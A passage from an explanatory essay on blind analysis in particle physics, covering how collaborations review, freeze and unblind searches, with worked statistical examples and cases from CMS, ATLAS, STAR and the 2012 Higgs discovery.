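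Junk and Lyons explain that starting with generous uncertainties can make the uncertainty on a combined result too small. An inflated uncertainty makes a measurement look more sensitive to a nuisance parameter than it is. When physicists combine that measurement with other results, the joint fit can constrain the parameter too much.

To rank the parameters, the analysts shift each one by its uncertainty, one at a time, and record how much the signal strength changes. In the example, a 20% uncertainty on the transfer factor changes the background by 4 events and the signal strength by 0.4. A 2% uncertainty on the background changes the signal strength by 0.04, so reviewers should focus on the transfer factor. For comparison, random scatter in a count of 30 events changes the signal strength by about 0.55.

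Fadol presents both kinds of plot twice, once with real data and once with an Asimov dataset. In the Asimov version the pulls are zero by design, so any constraint must come from how the analysts built the model. The real-data version shows whether the parameters also move. In the control region, the ranking shows shifts in signal strength of roughly 0.02 or less, which is reassuring, but it covers only experimental uncertainties, such as the luminosity and the efficiency for identifying electrons. The team may have dealt with theoretical uncertainties elsewhere, but a reviewer could not tell from the ranking how large they were.

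### Injected signals and goodness of fit

The fit must also be able to find a signal. In a signal injection test, the analysts add a simulated signal of known strength to artificial data and check whether the fit recovers that strength. They need many trials because individual results vary. In the example, results for an injected strength of 1 would scatter by about 0.55, so a single result of 0.8 is unremarkable. If 1000 artificial datasets average 0.8, however, the fit is clearly biased, because the average is accurate to about 0.02. The fit may be treating part of the signal as background. To pass, it should give an average that matches the injected strength, including when that strength is zero.

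Fadol used upper limits for this test. For new particles of 320 and 220 GeV, the limit on the signal strength was 0.28 with no injected signal. With injected strengths of 1, 2 and 10, it was 1.33, 2.42 and 11.03. The limit was above the injected strength in all 18 tests with a signal, across six mass combinations. If it had been below, the search might have ruled out a particle that exists.

One row of the results still looks odd. A larger signal fluctuates more, so the gap between the limit and the injected strength should grow as the injected strength increases. It does for five of the six combinations. For the heaviest one, 2090 and 1000 GeV, the gap is 0.18 at a strength of 1 and 0.27 at 2, but only 0.03 at 10. The cause may be harmless, such as a cap on the range of values tested in the fit. This row would pass if the only requirement were a limit above the injected strength, but a careful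 reviewer would ask about the small gap at 10.

A goodness-of-fit test measures how well the model describes the data. Before unblinding, analysts apply it to the control and validation regions. Suppose they divide the 400 control events into ten bins by energy, scale the simulation to the same total, and find a χ² of 14 for 9 degrees of freedom. A correct model would give a χ² at least this large about 12% of the time, so the fit passes if the threshold is 5%. A failure would mean that the simulation has the wrong energy distribution, which would make the transfer factor doubtful even if the total were right.

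When bins contain few events, the textbook χ² probabilities are unreliable. Marini reports that CMS instead generates artificial datasets from the model and compares the real result with the results from those datasets. CMS also uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the shapes of two distributions, and a generalised χ² based on the likelihood.

A bad model can still fit well if its uncertainties are large enough, because the nuisance parameters can then adjust it to almost any data. Reviewers should therefore recheck the pulls when a fit is nearly perfect. The goodness-of-fit test is also uninformative for a signal region that consists of a single count, because a free signal strength can match any count above the background exactly.

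### Freezing the selection and the code

All these checks apply to one version of the analysis. If the analysts changed a cut afterwards, the transfer factor, validation test and expected sensitivity could all change. The frozen strategy also covers machine-learning methods, which CMS analysts train before they look at the result, according to Marini.

Reviewers need a written list of the cuts and a software version that reproduces the numbers in the note. The second requirement is hard to meet because thousands of people use and change the same software. An update can invalidate a calibration even if it is an improvement. For example, if a new version finds more particle tracks, the old measurement of how many tracks the software misses is no longer correct.

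Junk and Lyons describe how particle physicists keep compiled copies of every software release that anyone in the collaboration still uses, along with its configuration files and data. Users have to choose a version explicitly. The system then selects matching versions of everything else, and reports an error if two requests are inconsistent. This lets a reviewer check that the frozen code still predicts 20 background events.

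This does not show that the code is correct, because a bug will give the same wrong answer every time. Reviewers in the four-lepton search requested the list of events that survive each cut, which is more useful for checking correctness. Starting from the raw number of simulated events, they can see whether a cut removes far more signal than it should. If two teams have written separate code, the teams can compare their lists step by step and find where the lists diverge.

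The plan should also cover how to choose between results, because a team could freeze every cut and still choose the answer it liked best. Lyons recommends deciding in advance how to present the collaboration's result if several groups analyse the same data for the same purpose. Experiments at LEP, the LHC's predecessor, often chose one analysis before anyone knew the values and used the others only as confirmation.

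### The statistics committee

Some of these problems are too specialised for the conveners or a three-person review committee. Large collaborations sometimes have a statistics committee of members who are expert in data analysis. Junk and Lyons recommend at least six members, and preferably more. Statistical problems can take a long time to understand, and the experts sometimes disagree.

The hardest questions are usually about systematic uncertainties: which sources to include, how large they are before the fit, how much the data may constrain them and how they enter the final result. In the example, the committee could advise whether 20% is a sensible uncertainty for the transfer factor and whether the fit should be free to reduce it.

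Junk and Lyons urge analysts to consult the statistics committee when they start, so that they find any flaw in their method before the collaboration reviews it. The committee they describe mainly gives advice. They write about large experiments in general, and their detailed account of a review comes from CDF, an older experiment in the United States. Lyons recommends the CMS statistics committee's web pages to other physicists, but that does not establish whether CMS requires the committee's consent before unblinding.

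Each collaboration needs its own committee because the results are confidential and rivals might give biased advice. Rivals could benefit if a competitor used larger uncertainties and its result looked less reliable. Junk and Lyons write that even the fear of biased advice is enough to prevent joint committees.

### What a program could score

CMS already automates some of the simpler checks. A CMS tool reads the inputs to a fit and flags empty processes, very small signals and any uncertainty that changes the size of a process by more than 10%. The Combine documentation also refers to standard checks that the CMS Higgs group applies to all such inputs.

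A flag from the first tool does not mean that there is an error. It would flag a 20% uncertainty on the transfer factor even if 20% were the right value. If the analysts had wrongly put in 5%, it would let that through. Most of the other checks could similarly be divided between a program and a person:

| Check | What a program could score | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Control region | Number of events and expected share of signal | Whether the background there resembles the background in the signal region |
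| Closure test | Difference between the predicted and the known count | Whether the test sample is independent enough |
| Validation region | Difference in standard deviations | Whether it tests the uncertain part of the extrapolation |
| Expected sensitivity | Significance or limit from the Asimov dataset | Whether the search is worth unblinding |
| Pulls and constraints | Parameters that exceed a threshold | Whether a constraint makes physical sense |
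| Ranking | Size of each effect on the result | Whether an important uncertainty is missing |
| Signal injection | Average difference from the injected strength | Whether the simulated signals are realistic |
| Goodness of fit | Probability of a worse fit | What caused a bad fit |
| Frozen code | Whether it reproduces the numbers in the note | Whether the method is right |

The division is not always clear in advance. In the four-lepton search, reviewers asked whether the subregions overlapped, which a program could check by looking for events that appear in more than one. They also noticed that the signal peak in a plot looked much wider whether the team varied the energy resolution up or down. A better resolution should make the peak narrower. Fadol answered that the variation was only 1.4% of the width in either direction, which would hardly be visible. The reviewers noticed this without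 a test, though a test for this kind of problem is easy to write once someone has seen it.

A missing uncertainty is harder to test for. Junk and Lyons call neglected or wrongly dismissed sources of error the most problematic kind, and note that they are sometimes unknown when the experiment is designed. Suppose a process that nobody simulated adds 4 events to the signal region and none to the other regions. The control region still has 400 events, and the validation region still agrees with its prediction. The closure test passes because the simulated samples lack the process too. The Asimov fit is perfect, and the ranking omits the uncertainty because nobody has entered it.

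A program could compare the list of uncertainties with those in earlier searches, which would catch an omission if another team had already thought of that source. If the source is new, the collaboration depends on a reviewer who knows the detector or the theory well enough to ask about it. Opening a fraction of the signal region first would not help much, because a tenth of the data would contain an average of only 0.4 extra events.

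## What keeps analysts from looking early

ATLAS and CMS largely trust their analysts not to look early. A large experiment shares its reconstructed data (the tracks and energies worked out from the detector's signals) with all of its members, according to Junk and Lyons. Calibration and reconstruction take so much work that physicists usually do them only once for everyone. Analysts need these data for their control region, but the same data include the events in their signal region. Blinding can be as simple as a line in the analysts' own program that leaves those events out of every plot, and the analysts can delete that line.

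Junk and Lyons write that blinding relies on the good faith of members not to look, and they mention no password, encryption or separate storage. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, by S. V. Chekanov of Argonne National Laboratory, describes small LHC teams with "easy access to data". Neither source documents a technical lock at ATLAS or CMS. One may still exist, because both collaborations keep their detailed rules on internal pages and a single physics group could have its own arrangement.

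### Looking by accident

An analyst can also learn a blinded result by accident. Suppose a wide selection consists of a control region with 400 events, a validation region with 58 and the signal region. If the total, 489, appears in a log file, anyone who reads it can work out that the signal region contains 489 − 400 − 58 = 31 events.

Leaks from other groups are harder to prevent, because one group's control sample is sometimes another group's signal sample. Suppose a second group uses the same selection to measure one of its backgrounds. It opens the region, finds 31 events where the simulation predicts 20, and shows the plot at a meeting that the first group attends. The first group now knows its result, although nobody has broken a rule. Locking the region for everyone would prevent this, but it would also stop the second group from doing its own analysis.

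Junk and Lyons think machine learning has made this less of a problem. Many searches now sort events by a score from an algorithm trained to find one particular signal, and a histogram of that score is unlikely to mean much to a group looking for something else. This helps prevent groups from accidentally unblinding each other, but it doesn't stop the team that trained the algorithm from looking early.

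Outsiders can check even less. Misiaszek and Rossi (2023), in *Direct detection of dark matter*, a review of underground experiments, write that collaborations usually unblind in private, so everyone else has to rely on their colleagues' honesty and professionalism.

### One team that hides and analyses

Chekanov thinks strict blinding needs more than good faith. In the strictest version he describes, theory or a control region predicts the background well, and several teams develop their cuts independently, unblind at the same time and publish whatever they find. He argues that blinding works best when a technical team hides the signal region and other teams plan the analysis with the remaining data. At the LHC, the same team usually does many levels of the data processing, including reconstructing the signal region. A small team can then look at the region, intentionally or not, and Chekanov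 thinks the psychological effects are hard to overcome.

He is probably right about access, but the LHC experiments divide up more of the work than this suggests. In large collaborations, separate groups handle tasks such as calibrating electron energies and identifying jets from bottom quarks. Junk and Lyons count this as a protection against bias, because a calibration group has to serve every analysis and cannot easily favour the result one team hopes for. Chekanov relies on the same division of labour in his own proposal. For peak searches on a background that theory predicts poorly, he would drop most of the blinding and have analysts use these groups' standard selections unchanged.

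CMS says at least two independent teams usually carry out the steps of an analysis, while Chekanov says several independent groups rarely perform the same analysis with different methods. Both could be right if the CMS teams use the same method. But a second team with access to the same data mainly helps catch bugs, and cannot stop the first team from looking early.

Chekanov's own example of strict blinding is the LHC search that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. The experiments formally approved and fixed their selections before they examined the signal region. They had reliable predictions for signal and background, and earlier experiments had narrowed down the mass. So strict blinding is possible at the LHC without separate teams to hide the data, at least when theory leaves analysts few choices. It is unknown how often analysts look early in less favourable searches. Chekanov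 gives no figure, and he concedes that it is also difficult to say how many false discoveries blinding has prevented.

### What a peek spoils

A peek is harmful because it can influence the analysts' later choices. If they have already frozen every cut and method, knowing the count can influence little except whether they continue the search. Peeking while they are still tuning the cuts and methods is much worse, and most of the review would not reveal it.

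In the earlier example of tuning, the analysts raised the count from 22 to 28 by shifting four cuts. A reviewer would find a correct background estimate, an acceptable validation test and a fit that recovers injected signals. The error is in the claim that background alone gives 28 or more events only 5% of the time, which holds only if the analysts chose the cuts without seeing the count.

Analysts who have peeked can also choose a background method for the result it gives. Suppose two simulation programs predict 20 and 22 background events, both predictions are defensible, and the signal region contains 31 events. The excess is 2.3 standard deviations with the first prediction and 1.8 with the second. An analyst who has seen the count and wants a discovery can argue for the first program because it gives the larger excess. Reviewers who have not seen the count can still choose between the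 programs on their merits.

| Function of the approval | After an analyst has peeked during tuning |
|---|---|
| Finding errors in the background estimate | Survives, because the closure and validation tests use other data |
| Finding bugs in the code and the fit | Mostly survives, but the analysts may have stopped looking once the count seemed right |
| Getting an impartial opinion on the method | Survives if the reviewers do not know the count |
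| Preventing changes after approval | Survives if reviewers can compare the final code with the frozen version |
| Ensuring that the count did not influence the cuts | Lost |
| Giving the significance its usual meaning | Lost, unless the team uses new data |

According to Junk and Lyons, if reviewers discover that analysts tuned their selection to maximise the result, the analysts have to discard the data they used for tuning and use additional data. In the search that expects 10 signal events on a background of 20, discarding half of the data would lower the expected significance from 2.1 standard deviations to 1.5. If the team tuned on all of the data, it has to wait for more collisions.

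The remedy depends on someone finding out that an analyst looked early, and the penalty gives analysts a reason to keep quiet. A reviewer can look for cuts that do not perform best in simulation. If the expected sensitivity is best at a threshold of 0.90 and the team chose 0.88, the team should be able to explain why. But tuning is easiest when several thresholds are about equally good, and then choosing 0.88 would not look suspicious.

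### How STAR restricted access

The STAR collaboration at Brookhaven used something close to Chekanov's separate teams. It was looking for the chiral magnetic effect. When two heavy nuclei collide off-centre, their protons create a very strong magnetic field. Theory predicts that this field pushes positive and negative charges apart if the hot matter from the collision contains unequal numbers of left-handed and right-handed quarks. (Handedness describes how a particle spins relative to its direction of motion.)

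Ordinary processes can mimic this charge separation, so STAR compared two nuclei that each contain a total of 96 protons and neutrons. Ruthenium has 44 protons and zirconium has 40, so ruthenium should produce the stronger field. In *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data*, Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues (2019) expected the two nuclei to have similar backgrounds but to differ by roughly 15% in the square of the field. If the effect accounted for 20% of the measured charge separation, ruthenium would show about 3% more separation (0.2 × 15%). They estimated that STAR would need at least 1.2 billion events to establish this difference at five standard deviations.

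Because the result was a comparison, STAR could hide it by concealing which nucleus each event came from. It decided against stronger disguises, such as randomising the charges of the tracks, because the analysts needed the real charges to correct for the detector's efficiency. The analysts received the data in stages, after a rehearsal with collisions of gold nuclei:

| Stage | What the analysts received | What they could change |
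|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Files that combined events from both nuclei, roughly in time order | Cuts and code, until they committed the code to a repository |
| Separate but unlabelled | Files from single runs of about 30 minutes, with false run numbers and too few events to identify the nucleus | Corrections for individual runs, and code that depended on them |
| Open | All data, with the nucleus identified | Nothing, apart from correcting mistakes |

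Removing the name of the nucleus was not enough to hide its identity, so STAR also disguised the time stamps, the event and run numbers, and the hit rates in detectors close to the beam. It randomly dropped about 10% of the events from the mixed files so that analysts could not work out the nucleus from counters. STAR encrypted the mixing procedure. Only two experts knew it, and neither could work on a blind analysis.

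During the run, about 5% of the collaboration needed access to raw data to check their quality. Calibration experts also needed to know which nucleus was being used, and a committee had to select the good runs. All of these people recused themselves from the blind analyses. Where possible, STAR also kept the raw samples too small for the effect to be visible, for example under 10,000 events. With 1.2 billion events, STAR would measure a 3% difference to within about 0.6%, so with 10,000 it would measure it only to within about 200%.

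Recusal takes away a calibrator's say over the cuts, though it does not undo what the calibrator has seen. The calibrator could in principle still bias the result through the calibration, but would first have to carry out the charge-separation analysis to know which way to shift it.

STAR appointed its review committees, called godparent committees, early enough to follow the analyses as they developed. The committees could therefore see how the analysts had arrived at a method, which is hard to reconstruct from a finished note. If the analysts disagreed about whether to go ahead, STAR's management decided. Unblinding could not happen before the originally estimated date unless management judged all the blind analyses ready. This made it harder for a fast group to reveal the answer to a slower one.

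Before the freeze, each of the five participating groups calculated a few common quantities from the same data with its own code, and STAR required the numbers to be identical. *Investigation of Experimental Observables in Search of the Chiral Magnetic Effect* (2021) describes a plan for further tests after the freeze, which would run the frozen code on simulated events with different strengths of the effect to find out how sensitive the methods were.

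When STAR opened the data, someone from another group, or from outside the blind analyses, ran each group's code to produce the final results. The procedure also required a review afterwards to verify that the results came from the frozen code. Adam and colleagues allowed later changes only to fix arithmetic errors or unintended departures from the documented method. Analysts who made such a correction also had to publish the uncorrected result and explain the change.

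In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Results from Search for 'Chiral Magnetic Effect' at RHIC*, Aihong Tang, who co-chaired the group behind the search, says the analysis took three years and "lots of coordination".

ATLAS and CMS would find STAR's blinding hard to copy. STAR hid the same fact from all five groups, under rules that its council had accepted before the run. An LHC experiment would have to hide a different region from each search team while leaving that region open to any group that needed it as a control sample. It could more easily adopt other parts of the procedure, such as having an outsider run the frozen code. STAR also requires its papers on the 2018 data to state whether they followed the blinding procedure. Chekanov complains that published searches often don't describe how strictly the analysts were blinded, and recommends that they include this.

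### Criteria fixed too early

Dunlop (2021) presented STAR's result on 31 August 2021 in *Search for the Chiral Magnetic Effect with Isobar Collisions*. The criterion was "a significant excess" in ruthenium over zirconium in the quantities sensitive to the chiral magnetic effect (STAR Collaboration, 2021).

*Search for the Chiral Effect Using Isobar Collisions and BES-II* gives three conditions in mathematical form. The main quantity is the charge separation divided by the elliptic flow, which measures how unevenly particles fly out around the beam. STAR divided by the flow because the background grows with it. The ratio of the main quantity in ruthenium to that in zirconium had to be greater than 1 and greater than the same ratio for each of two comparison quantities, one of which the magnetic field should hardly affect.

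STAR analysed about 3.8 billion events and reached the planned precision of 0.4%, so a 3% excess would have stood out. But *Anomalous Transport In Low Dimension Materials* (2025) recounts that the main ratio was below 1. The journal paper, *Search for the chiral magnetic effect with isobar collisions* (2022), reports that no signature met the predefined criteria.

The backgrounds were less similar than the plan had assumed. Adam and colleagues had expected the two nuclei to produce almost the same number of particles, except in the most head-on collisions. But in collisions with a moderate overlap, STAR recorded an average of 89.5 tracks for ruthenium and 85.7 for zirconium. The background in the main quantity is roughly inversely proportional to the number of particles, so background alone would give a ruthenium-to-zirconium ratio of about 85.7/89.5 = 0.957.

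The main criterion could therefore have failed even if the effect had been as strong as the planners assumed. With 80% background and 20% signal, the ratio would have been about 0.8 × 0.957 + 0.2 × 1.15 = 0.996, still below 1. This estimate is rough because the two nuclei differ in other ways. *Nuclear Physics Confronts Relativistic Collisions Of Isobars* (2025) notes that a three-sided pattern in the particle flow was about 10% stronger for zirconium in the most head-on collisions, a difference no calculation had predicted. It also cites work showing that neutrons concentrated near the surface of the nuclei could reduce the difference in magnetic field by up to half.

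Evan Finch, the other co-chair of the search, told Brookhaven National Laboratory that a modestly strong signal would have been visible. How strong it had to be depends on the background, which STAR could not calculate properly until it opened the data. *Difference between signal and background of the chiral magnetic effect* (2023) cites a later STAR evaluation, which found that the effect accounts for at most about 10% of the measured charge separation, at 95% confidence. That limit is half the share the planners had assumed, but it lacks the same protection against bias because STAR made the evaluation after opening the data.

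STAR kept its criteria and reported that the data had not met them. Near the end of the paper, it separately discussed what it learned after unblinding. If the analysts had known the result while they could still change the criteria, they could have replaced the threshold of 1 with 0.957. There was a good physical reason for that change, but outsiders would have had trouble distinguishing it from an attempt to still claim the effect.

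The same restrictions kept the analysts from finding out that 1 was the wrong threshold. They could have learned this from the particle counts for each nucleus, but STAR determined these only at the start of the final stage, when the criteria were already frozen. In an LHC search, analysts would normally get such information from a control region that is open from the start. STAR could have asked a recused team to measure the average counts and pass on only their ratio before the freeze. This would still have carried some risk, because analysts who knew that ruthenium produces more particles might have guessed which unlabelled files came from ruthenium.

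## Opening the data in stages, and changes made afterwards

Once the reviewers have approved an analysis, the team can open the signal region all at once or in stages. Opening it in stages gives the team a chance to find a problem before it knows the result. If a search only counts events, there is little to stage inside the signal region, because the count is the result. The team can still open neighbouring regions first, look at parts of the fit before the signal strength, or open a fraction of the events.

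### One region at a time

Many teams start with the regions where they expect the least signal. When ATLAS looked for excited electrons, hypothetical heavier versions of the electron, it fitted the background in control regions, checked it in validation regions and only then unblinded the signal regions (*Search for excited electrons singly produced in proton-proton collisions*, 2019). In another ATLAS search, described in the thesis *Search for electroweak production of supersymmetric particles in compressed mass spectra* (2022), the team had to check the background model in the validation regions before anyone could look at data in the signal region.

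If a validation region disagrees with the prediction, it matters which bins disagree. A CMS search for the supersymmetric partner of the top quark, *Search for top squark production in fully-hadronic final states in proton-proton collisions* (2021), has a validation region with 19 bins. The search looks for events with a lot of missing momentum, which invisible particles would have carried off. Fifteen bins have less missing momentum than the search region but otherwise the same basic requirements. The other four test higher missing momentum, and the team separated them from the search region by requiring a different angle between the missing momentum and the jets. If the data matched the prediction in the fifteen bins but exceeded it in all of the other four, reviewers would suspect that the prediction fails at high missing momentum, where the signal would be.

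Analysts who work with validation data for months can adjust the background method until its predictions match that data. DarkSide-50, an underground search for dark matter, kept some of its test data hidden until later. *DarkSide-50 532-day Dark Matter Search with Low-Radioactivity Argon* (2018) describes a hidden box larger than any search region the team expected to use. The team opened parts of the box outside the final region, first to study particular backgrounds and later to test its predictions once they were mature. An LHC team could do the same by hiding more data than it needs to.

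A team that hides its result behind an offset can also unblind in stages. At the Swiss institute PSI, two teams tested whether the neutron has an electric dipole moment, a slight separation of charge inside it. *Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI* (2019) describes two layers of offsets. Removing the secondary layer let the teams compare their results while the primary offset still hid the answer. If the results had disagreed, the teams would have looked for the reason while still blinded. The results agreed, and the collaboration removed the primary offset after it had evaluated all the systematic effects.

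### Parts of the fit

Some choices depend on the data in the signal region. CMS looked for a heavy particle that decays into a Z and a Higgs boson by fitting a smooth background curve to the signal-region data. *Search for a heavy resonance decaying into a Z and a Higgs* (2024) explains how the team chose the curve with an F-test, which checks whether an extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would. The team first ran the test on simulated events in the signal region and real data in the validation region, then repeated it on the real signal-region data, which confirmed the choice. A plan should specify beforehand what happens if the repeated test favours another curve, because by then the team can see how each curve changes the signal.

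A team could also look at the pulls and the goodness of fit before it displays the signal strength. But these diagnostics can give the result away. In *Search for long-lived neutral particles in pp collisions* (2019), ATLAS predicted the background from three neighbouring regions using two unrelated cuts, and published the estimates from before and after it included the signal region:

| Selection | Prediction without signal-region data | Observed | Background after a fit that includes them |
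|---|---|---|---|
| High energy | 6.7 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Low energy | 2.5 | 7 | 5.3 |

The second fit assumes no signal, so any extra events can only raise its background estimate. Anyone who saw the estimate rise from 2.5 to 5.3 would know there was an excess, even without seeing the count. Reviewers should judge the excess against the first estimate and its uncertainty. If the background were exactly 2.5, a count of 7 or more would happen about 1% of the time. But the estimate of 2.5 is based on a region with only 2 events, and allowing for this raises the probability to about 15%.

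### What a tenth of the data gives away

Opening a tenth of the signal region tests the whole analysis on real data. *Blinding thoughts*, a set of slides from Jefferson Lab, an American accelerator laboratory, describes one physicist's routine. The analyst tunes the simulation to a 10% sample, tunes the cuts on the simulation and checks them against the sample. After testing the search on artificial data with a fake signal, the analyst writes a formal note and asks the collaboration for permission to open the rest. The sample has to be large enough to identify the backgrounds and small enough not to bias the full result. It must also be typical of the rest, so taking every tenth event is safer than taking the first tenth of the run.

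In the search that expects 20 background events and 10 signal events, the sample would contain about 2 background events and 1 signal event. The uncertainty on the signal strength would grow by a factor of √10, from 0.55 with all the data to about 1.7, so the sample could not distinguish a signal from no signal. It would also be a poor check of the background, because a 50% error would add only one event on average. It would still catch a gross mistake, such as a forgotten cut that lets in ten times too many events.

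A larger region makes a better check. With 2000 expected background events, the sample would contain 200 ± 14, and a 20% error would stand out as an excess of 40. But a signal of 400 events in the full data would produce the same excess, so the team might already have learned the result.

The sample's estimate is also correlated with the full estimate, because the sample is part of the full data. The full estimate is 0.1 times the sample's estimate plus 0.9 times the estimate from the rest. If the full estimate has variance σ², the sample's estimate has variance 10σ². The sample and the rest are independent, so the covariance between the sample's estimate and the full estimate is 0.1 × 10σ² = σ². Dividing by the two standard deviations, √10 σ and σ, gives a correlation of 1/√10, or about 0.32.

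Suppose there is no signal and the sample contains 5 events instead of 2, which is 2.1 standard deviations high. The team should now expect 5 + 18 = 23 events in total, which is 2.1 × 0.32 = 0.67 standard deviations above 20.

Knowing this does little harm unless the team uses it to make a choice. Suppose five variants of the analysis look equally good in simulation, and the team picks the one with the largest excess in the sample. The highest of five independent standard normal numbers averages 1.16, so the choice biases the full result by 1.16 × 0.32 = 0.37 standard deviations, or about 1.6 events on a background of 20. This bias raises the chance of a false three-sigma result from 0.13% to about 0.3%. If the team had chosen using all the data, the bias would be 1.16 standard deviations and the chance would be about 0.7%.

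The real bias would usually be smaller, because variants of one analysis share most of their events. A fluctuation in the shared events moves all five results together, so it does not affect which is highest. If any two variants share 90% of their events, the differences between them shrink by a factor of √(1 − 0.9), and the bias falls to 0.12 standard deviations.

Under Junk and Lyons's stricter remedy, a team that uses early data to tune its analysis must leave those data out of the final result to call the analysis fully blind. The remaining data fluctuate independently of the early data, so choosing a variant using the early data doesn't bias the final result. Leaving out 10% of the data increases the uncertainty by about 5% (a factor of 1/√0.9) and lowers the expected significance in the example from 2.1 to 2.0.

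| Fraction opened | Uncertainty compared with the full data | Bias from the best of five independent variants | Increase in uncertainty if the team drops the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 times | 0.12 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4.5 times | 0.26 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 0.37 | 5% |
| 20% | 2.2 times | 0.52 | 12% |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 0.82 | 41% |

*A Direct Detection Search for Hidden Sector New Particles* (2021), a proposal for an electron-beam experiment, considers tuning the selection on a small sample of the data and then applying it unchanged to the full data set, including that sample. If the variants of the selection overlap heavily, the bias would be about as small as the significance lost by dropping a tenth of the data. Dropping the sample is still better in most searches, because readers can see a 5% loss of precision but not how many variants the team tried. Junk and Lyons add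 that a team can choose the sample size that gives the best sensitivity, if it does so in advance.

ATLAS split its data for a related reason when it searched for a rare decay of B mesons into two muons. *Search for Pure Leptonic B Decays at ATLAS and CMS* (2013) reports that the team hid the mass range from 5066 to 5666 MeV until it had settled the cuts. Outside that range, the team used odd-numbered events to choose the cuts and even-numbered events to estimate the background. If it had used the same events for both, it would have tended to choose cuts that happened to remove many of those events, and the background estimate would have been too low.

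### What approval commits the team to

Junk and Lyons consider a procedure fully blind only if the whole collaboration, in approving the unblinding, agrees to accept the result without changing any step of the analysis. For the strictest kind of blinding, *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* specifically rules out changes that would reduce a disagreement with the standard model.

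Lyons describes an unwritten rule that a team should change nothing after unblinding "unless people would regard you as stupid not to do so". Without that exception, a team that found a mistake after unblinding would have to publish it. His example is a search for dark matter in which every candidate event occurred at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. The team would be right to investigate this whatever result it had hoped for.

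Most errors are less obvious, and stopping bias affects which ones a team looks for. Suppose the search finds 31 events on a background of 20, an excess of 2.3 standard deviations. The team then discovers a missing correction that raises the background to 23, and the excess falls to 1.6. The correction may be right, but the team might not have looked for it if the count had been 20. Reviewers can reduce this bias by deciding before unblinding which checks the team will run afterwards, whatever the result.

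Klein and Roodman also allow corrections, and see no reason to publish an analysis known to be wrong just because it was blind. In response, *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) describes a case in which experimenters apparently did so. They knew one of the masses in their apparatus only to 1%, while someone outside the collaboration knew the exact value. They later improved the analysis, but still published the earlier measurement. Calling that measurement "known to be wrong" seems harsh, because they also published the improvements and readers could compare the two. STAR similarly requires the uncorrected result alongside any correction.

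Researchers in other fields have documented such changes in more detail than most LHC searches do. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024) calculates part of the muon's magnetism from theory. A script unblinded the result, inserted it into the manuscript and drew the plots without human intervention. The team later made four changes, some of them in response to referees. Together, these raised the central value by 0.14%, less than a third of the total uncertainty, and raised the uncertainty itself by 3%. These figures let readers see that the changes had little effect.

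A team may also have to make changes after unblinding because its plan was incomplete. *CMB Data Analysis in the example of the POLARBEAR experiment* (2026), a thesis on the faint radiation left over from the early universe, describes such a case. The team added noise from real maps to simulated maps without fully considering that the maps' pixels affect the two differently. After unblinding, it wrote new code to account for this. The thesis recommends that teams make their entire software reproducible before unblinding and then run exactly the same software on the opened data. This would also show reviewers whether the team had left out a step.

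It is harder to establish who must agree to a change at ATLAS or CMS. CMS says publicly that the collaboration scrutinises unblinded results further before it releases them. In the three-boson search, a change would have had to satisfy both the ARC and the whole collaboration, but it is unclear whether the conveners would also have had to sign off. Those who agree to a change should at least include the people who approved the frozen method, since they know what the team promised, although their opinion is less independent now that they also know the result.

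The Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe, partly avoided this by unblinding in two steps, first the galaxy catalogues and then the cosmological results. According to *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), the survey approved several small updates and bug fixes between the two steps. The second layer of blinding also protected the results from an oversight that most of the collaboration learned of only after the final step.

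### The Higgs search of 2012

By early 2012, CMS physicists knew where a Higgs boson might appear. In their 2011 data, events with two photons showed an excess of about three standard deviations near a mass of 125 GeV, or less than two after allowing for the chance of a similar excess anywhere in the search range. ATLAS had an excess near the same mass. CMS analysed the 2012 data blind to avoid choosing selection criteria that might artificially enhance the excess, according to its statement on the discovery (CMS, 2012).

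*Observation and Measurement of a Standard Model Higgs Boson-like Diphoton Resonance* (Yang, 2015) describes the unblinding of the two-photon search, which Yang presented to the collaboration. The team hid the whole range from 110 to 150 GeV, not just the area around 125 GeV. Data amounts below are in inverse femtobarns (fb⁻¹), the usual unit for the size of an LHC data set.

| Date in 2012 | Step |
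|---|---|
| About a week before 15 June | Pre-approval, based on expected results for the first 1.5 fb⁻¹ of 2012 data and the 2011 data |
| 14 June, about 3:00 | The team postpones unblinding its main analysis |
| 14 June, afternoon | Permission to unblind the simpler analysis on 3.1 fb⁻¹ |
| 15 June, about 3:00 | Two teams open the data |
| 15 June, 15:30 | Presentation to the collaboration |
| 4 July | Public announcement |

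In this search, permission to unblind came only about a week after pre-approval. *A Brief History for the Search and Discovery of the Higgs Particle* (2014) attributes the timing of the unblinding to the date of a major summer conference. The deadline must have put pressure on the reviewers, although the team was updating methods it had already used on the 2011 data.

Before opening the data, two teams using independent software compared their event counts and expected results until these agreed. Both teams then found excesses near 125 GeV in several event categories. Combined with the 2011 data, the excess was about four standard deviations.

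This was the simpler analysis, which used fixed cuts. The main analysis used machine learning, and its better sensitivity was equivalent to having more than 40% extra data. Before seeing the data, the team postponed the main analysis until it had an updated simulation to train the algorithm. It then finished that analysis knowing that the simpler one had found an excess. The final result used 5.3 fb⁻¹ from 2012, including the 3.1 fb⁻¹ already opened. If both analyses had selected the same events, their 2012 results would have had a correlation of √(3.1/5.3) = 0.76. A team still free to tune its analysis could have used its knowledge of the excess, but this team had already named its main analysis and trained the algorithm on simulation. The final significance was 4.1, hardly more than the simpler analysis had found.

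Requiring approval before unblinding gave less protection to the 2011 data. According to the discovery paper, *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012), CMS also followed the blind procedure when it reanalysed those data with modified cuts. But its physicists had already seen the excess in an earlier analysis, which used "similar but less formal procedures". They could have preferred cuts that they knew would keep the excess, even without looking at the data again.

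The new data were therefore the cleaner test. Independent excesses add roughly in quadrature, so if the 2011 data alone gave an excess of 3 standard deviations and the combined excess was 4.1, the 2012 data contributed about √(4.1² − 3²) = 2.8. Background alone would produce an excess that large in only about one in 400 searches at a mass chosen in advance. ATLAS later used the same idea in a general search for new particles. *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (2018) describes using a sufficiently unusual deviation in one data set to define the signal region for a new data set of at least similar size, which analysts can keep blinded until the end.

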